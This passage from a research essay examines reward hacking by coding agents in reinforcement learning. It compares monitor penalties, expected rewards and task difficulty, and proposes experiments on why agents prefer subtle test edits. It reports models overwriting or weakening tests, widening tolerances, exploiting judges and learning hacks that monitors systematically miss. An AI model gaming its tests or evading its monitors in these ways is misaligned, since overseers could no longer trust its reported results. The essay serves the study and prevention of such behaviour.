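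The paper's introduction attributes this result to both the monitor and a filter that removed badly specified tasks, but the figures compare training with and without the monitor. The monitor mainly checked for copied solutions, such as an agent searching for the original pull request or opening the published fix. It also determined which passes counted as clean, so a weakened assertion it missed would have counted as honest work. So the experiment shows that penalties can suppress shortcuts a monitor detects, but it can't show whether subtle edits to tests increased. The team reduced the risk of missed shortcuts by having another agent review samples of successful and flagged attempts for new ones, and then updating the monitor.

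Penalties don't always work this well. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising hacks detected in a model's written reasoning could leave the hacking in place and make the reasoning less revealing. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on LeetCode problems in an environment where its code could overwrite the function that ran the tests. They ran each condition with ten different random seeds.

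Without a monitor, the model learned to hack in all ten runs on the standard problems. The researchers then penalised hacks detected by either a language model judge or a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity). Most of these runs still ended in hacking, often because the model learned hacks that the monitor missed.

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly reversing some of the correct labels. Simulated monitors with an accuracy of 70% or 90% suppressed hacking as well as, or better than, real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. Random errors give the model no pattern to learn, but a real monitor may miss the same kind of hack every time.

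Suppose an agent makes 80 deletions and 20 tolerance edits, and two monitors each catch 80% of these changes. The first misses a random fifth of them, while the second catches every deletion but no tolerance edits. With the rewards in the earlier example, a tolerance edit has an expected reward of −0.36 under the first monitor. Under the second it earns 0.6, twice the reward for honest work. A monitor's overall accuracy therefore may not show whether training would favour subtle edits.

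The researchers used an expected-reward calculation of their own to explain the results with a monitor that is 90% accurate. Code that compiles earns 0.5 points, passing the tests earns another 3, and a flag from the monitor costs 3:

- Hacking always passes, and the monitor flags it 90% of the time. It is worth 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.
- Honest attempts pass about 35% of the time, and the monitor wrongly flags 10% of them. They are worth 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

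With a monitor that is 70% accurate, the same calculation gives 1.4 for hacking and 0.65 for honest work. The two are equal at an accuracy of about 82%. False alarms reduce the reward for honest work, an effect the simpler formula leaves out.

In the experiments, small penalties and monitors that flagged few hacks failed to stop hacking, as the calculation suggests. Very strong penalties caused some runs to end up producing only wrong answers. This happened in 40% of the runs when the researchers set the maximum penalty at twice the reward for correct code and scaled it with the monitor's suspicion score.

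Even with perfect detection, hacking still took over in four of ten runs when the researchers only removed successful hacks from the training data and didn't penalise them. Attempts that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem stayed in the data, so training continued to reinforce the overwriting. The same mechanism could have caused useless test edits to persist in *FrogNano*.

Wong and colleagues recommend checking monitors for systematic errors as well as accuracy, using stronger judges, and accepting more false alarms to catch more hacks. In their tests, the judges GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B had similar accuracy before training, but the model solved 19.4% of the test problems after training with GLM 5.1 and only 12.7% after training with Qwen3 235B. These lessons come mainly from one small model that didn't write out its reasoning, and may not apply equally to larger agents.

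*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a better outcome from a flat penalty on detected hacks, which allowed a model's genuine performance to recover and keep improving in a test environment built to study reward hacking. Together with the Qwen team's result, this suggests that penalties can work well when the monitor reliably detects the hacks the agent uses.

### Hard tasks and faulty tests

Honest work brings an agent the least reward on tasks it can rarely solve, and in several experiments hacking was more common on such tasks. When Wong and colleagues used easier problems, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in hacking fell from 100% to 60%. The model could initially solve about 49% of the easier problems, compared with 20% of the standard ones.

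Expected reward alone doesn't explain this improvement. On the easier problems, an honest attempt was initially worth about 2 points, while a successful hack still earned 3.5. The researchers suggest that frequent correct solutions give training more honest behaviour to reinforce, which works against hacking. When hacking did occur on the easier problems, it started 70 steps later on average. Training on these problems for twice as long produced only minor changes, so the easier problems seem to have done more than delay hacking.

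Lyu and colleagues found an even sharper difference between hard and easy problems. Their model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 on easy ones. It initially solved about 17% of the hard problems and 76% of the easy ones. On a hard problem, an accepted exploit was often the only attempt in its group to earn a reward, so it received about 2.6 times as much credit as on an easy one.

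Agents also hack more on harder tasks when they are tested without any training. Thaman made tasks harder by adding steps, enlarging the data or tightening the limits, without changing the available shortcuts. Every model used the shortcuts more often, including models that had never used them on the standard tasks.

Developers can therefore reduce the pressure through their choice of tasks. For most of *FrogNano*'s training, Kim and colleagues aimed for tasks that the current agent solved in half of its attempts, because an agent learns little from tasks it always or never solves. With the illustrative rewards used earlier, an honest attempt at such a task would have an average reward of 0.5, compared with 0.36 for widening a tolerance. In the final round they switched to harder tasks, which kept the agent improving but made honest attempts less likely to succeed.

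On a task with faulty tests, an honest attempt may get no reward. The Qwen team found that tasks its model never solved were much more likely to be badly specified. One task description was just "do-while loop", although the tests also required an unrelated operator. If the agent can edit such tests, even an edit with a small expected reward does better than an honest attempt. The team's quality filter removes these tasks, which eliminates the cases where cheating is the only way to get a reward.

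### Other reasons for making small edits

Even if agents prefer subtle edits, the cause may be imitation of people rather than differences in detection during training. Programmers often widen tolerances and add skip markers, and language models learn from large amounts of their code.

Some evidence suggests that behaviour learned before reinforcement learning can determine whether hacking spreads later. *Countdown-Code* describes an experiment in which researchers removed every example of hacking from the fine-tuning data and then ran the same reinforcement learning as before. Hacking stayed close to zero throughout. According to Lyu and colleagues, the same project found that hacking could resurface even when only about 1% of the fine-tuning examples contained it. The hacking examples came from models, so these results don't show that agents copy human habits in particular.

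Weak assertions can also result from limited skill. *SWE Atlas* reports that leading agents often wrote extensive tests whose weak assertions passed on deliberately broken code. The benchmark penalises such tests, so the agents had nothing to gain from writing them. This evidence concerns new tests, but an agent that doesn't recognise a weak assertion when writing a test may also miss one when editing a test.

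The agent may sometimes misunderstand the task, believing that a test is outdated or that the user wants the tests changed to match the new code. GPT-5 cheated much less under the strictest *ImpossibleBench* prompt, which fits this explanation, but an agent that understood the looser instructions and ignored them might also cheat less under a stricter prompt.

The agent may also simply make the smallest edit that gets the test to pass. Pytest prints the failing assertion, so editing that line is an obvious next step. An agent could do this even if it had never been penalised for deleting tests.

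Convenience influences how often models hack. In one experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played Wordle on a computer that also held a file containing the answer. Researchers made the file progressively harder to find and open over six levels, and the average hacking rate fell at each step. Two models cheated every time at the easiest level and never at the others.

It isn't obvious which test edit is most convenient. Deleting a file takes one short command, while widening a tolerance means finding the right line and choosing a number. An agent that minimises its own work might delete the file, and one that minimises the changed text might edit the tolerance.

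### Telling the explanations apart

None of these experiments let a model choose between deleting a test, skipping it and widening a tolerance, each with its own chance of detection. Wong and colleagues used a single loophole. The replacement test functions ranged from checking nothing to checking only the problem's simplest examples, but the researchers didn't report how common each form was or whether the mix changed under a monitor.

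A direct experiment would train copies of one model with different graders, on tasks where all three edits make the failing test pass. The table shows what should happen if detection determines which edits become more common, provided the model tries all three often enough.

| Grader | Expected change during training |
|---|---|
| Penalises no edits | all three can spread, starting with the most common |
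| Penalises deletions and skips | wider tolerances become more common |
| Penalises wider tolerances | deletions and skips become more common |
| Penalises all three equally often, at random | no edit gains an advantage from being harder to detect |
| Restores the original tests | no edit spreads because of its effect on the score |

The grader that penalises only wider tolerances is especially useful for testing why the model prefers small edits. If the model switches to deleting tests, that preference can't have been a fixed one. If it keeps widening tolerances despite the penalties, habit or misunderstanding is a better explanation.

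Such an experiment would show that detection can select for subtle edits, but existing agents may still have learned to make them in another way. To find out, developers would have to give the same tasks to versions of an agent saved before, during and after reinforcement learning. Subtle edits should already be common before reinforcement learning if the agent learned them by imitation, whereas they should become more common during it if detection is responsible, especially with graders that miss them.

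Other variations could test the remaining explanations. If the agent is misreading the task, clearer instructions should reduce all kinds of edits. To test whether the agent widens the tolerance because it is convenient, researchers could define the tolerance in five different files, so that widening it takes more work, while keeping the chance of detection the same.

Researchers would need to count each kind of edit per thousand attempts, because the share of subtle edits, such as loosened tolerances, can rise even when their number does not. Suppose an agent makes 40 deletions and 10 subtle edits per thousand attempts before training, and 2 deletions and 10 subtle edits afterwards. The share of subtle edits has risen from 20% to 83%, but only because the penalties have removed most of the deletions, not because they have pushed the agent towards subtle edits.
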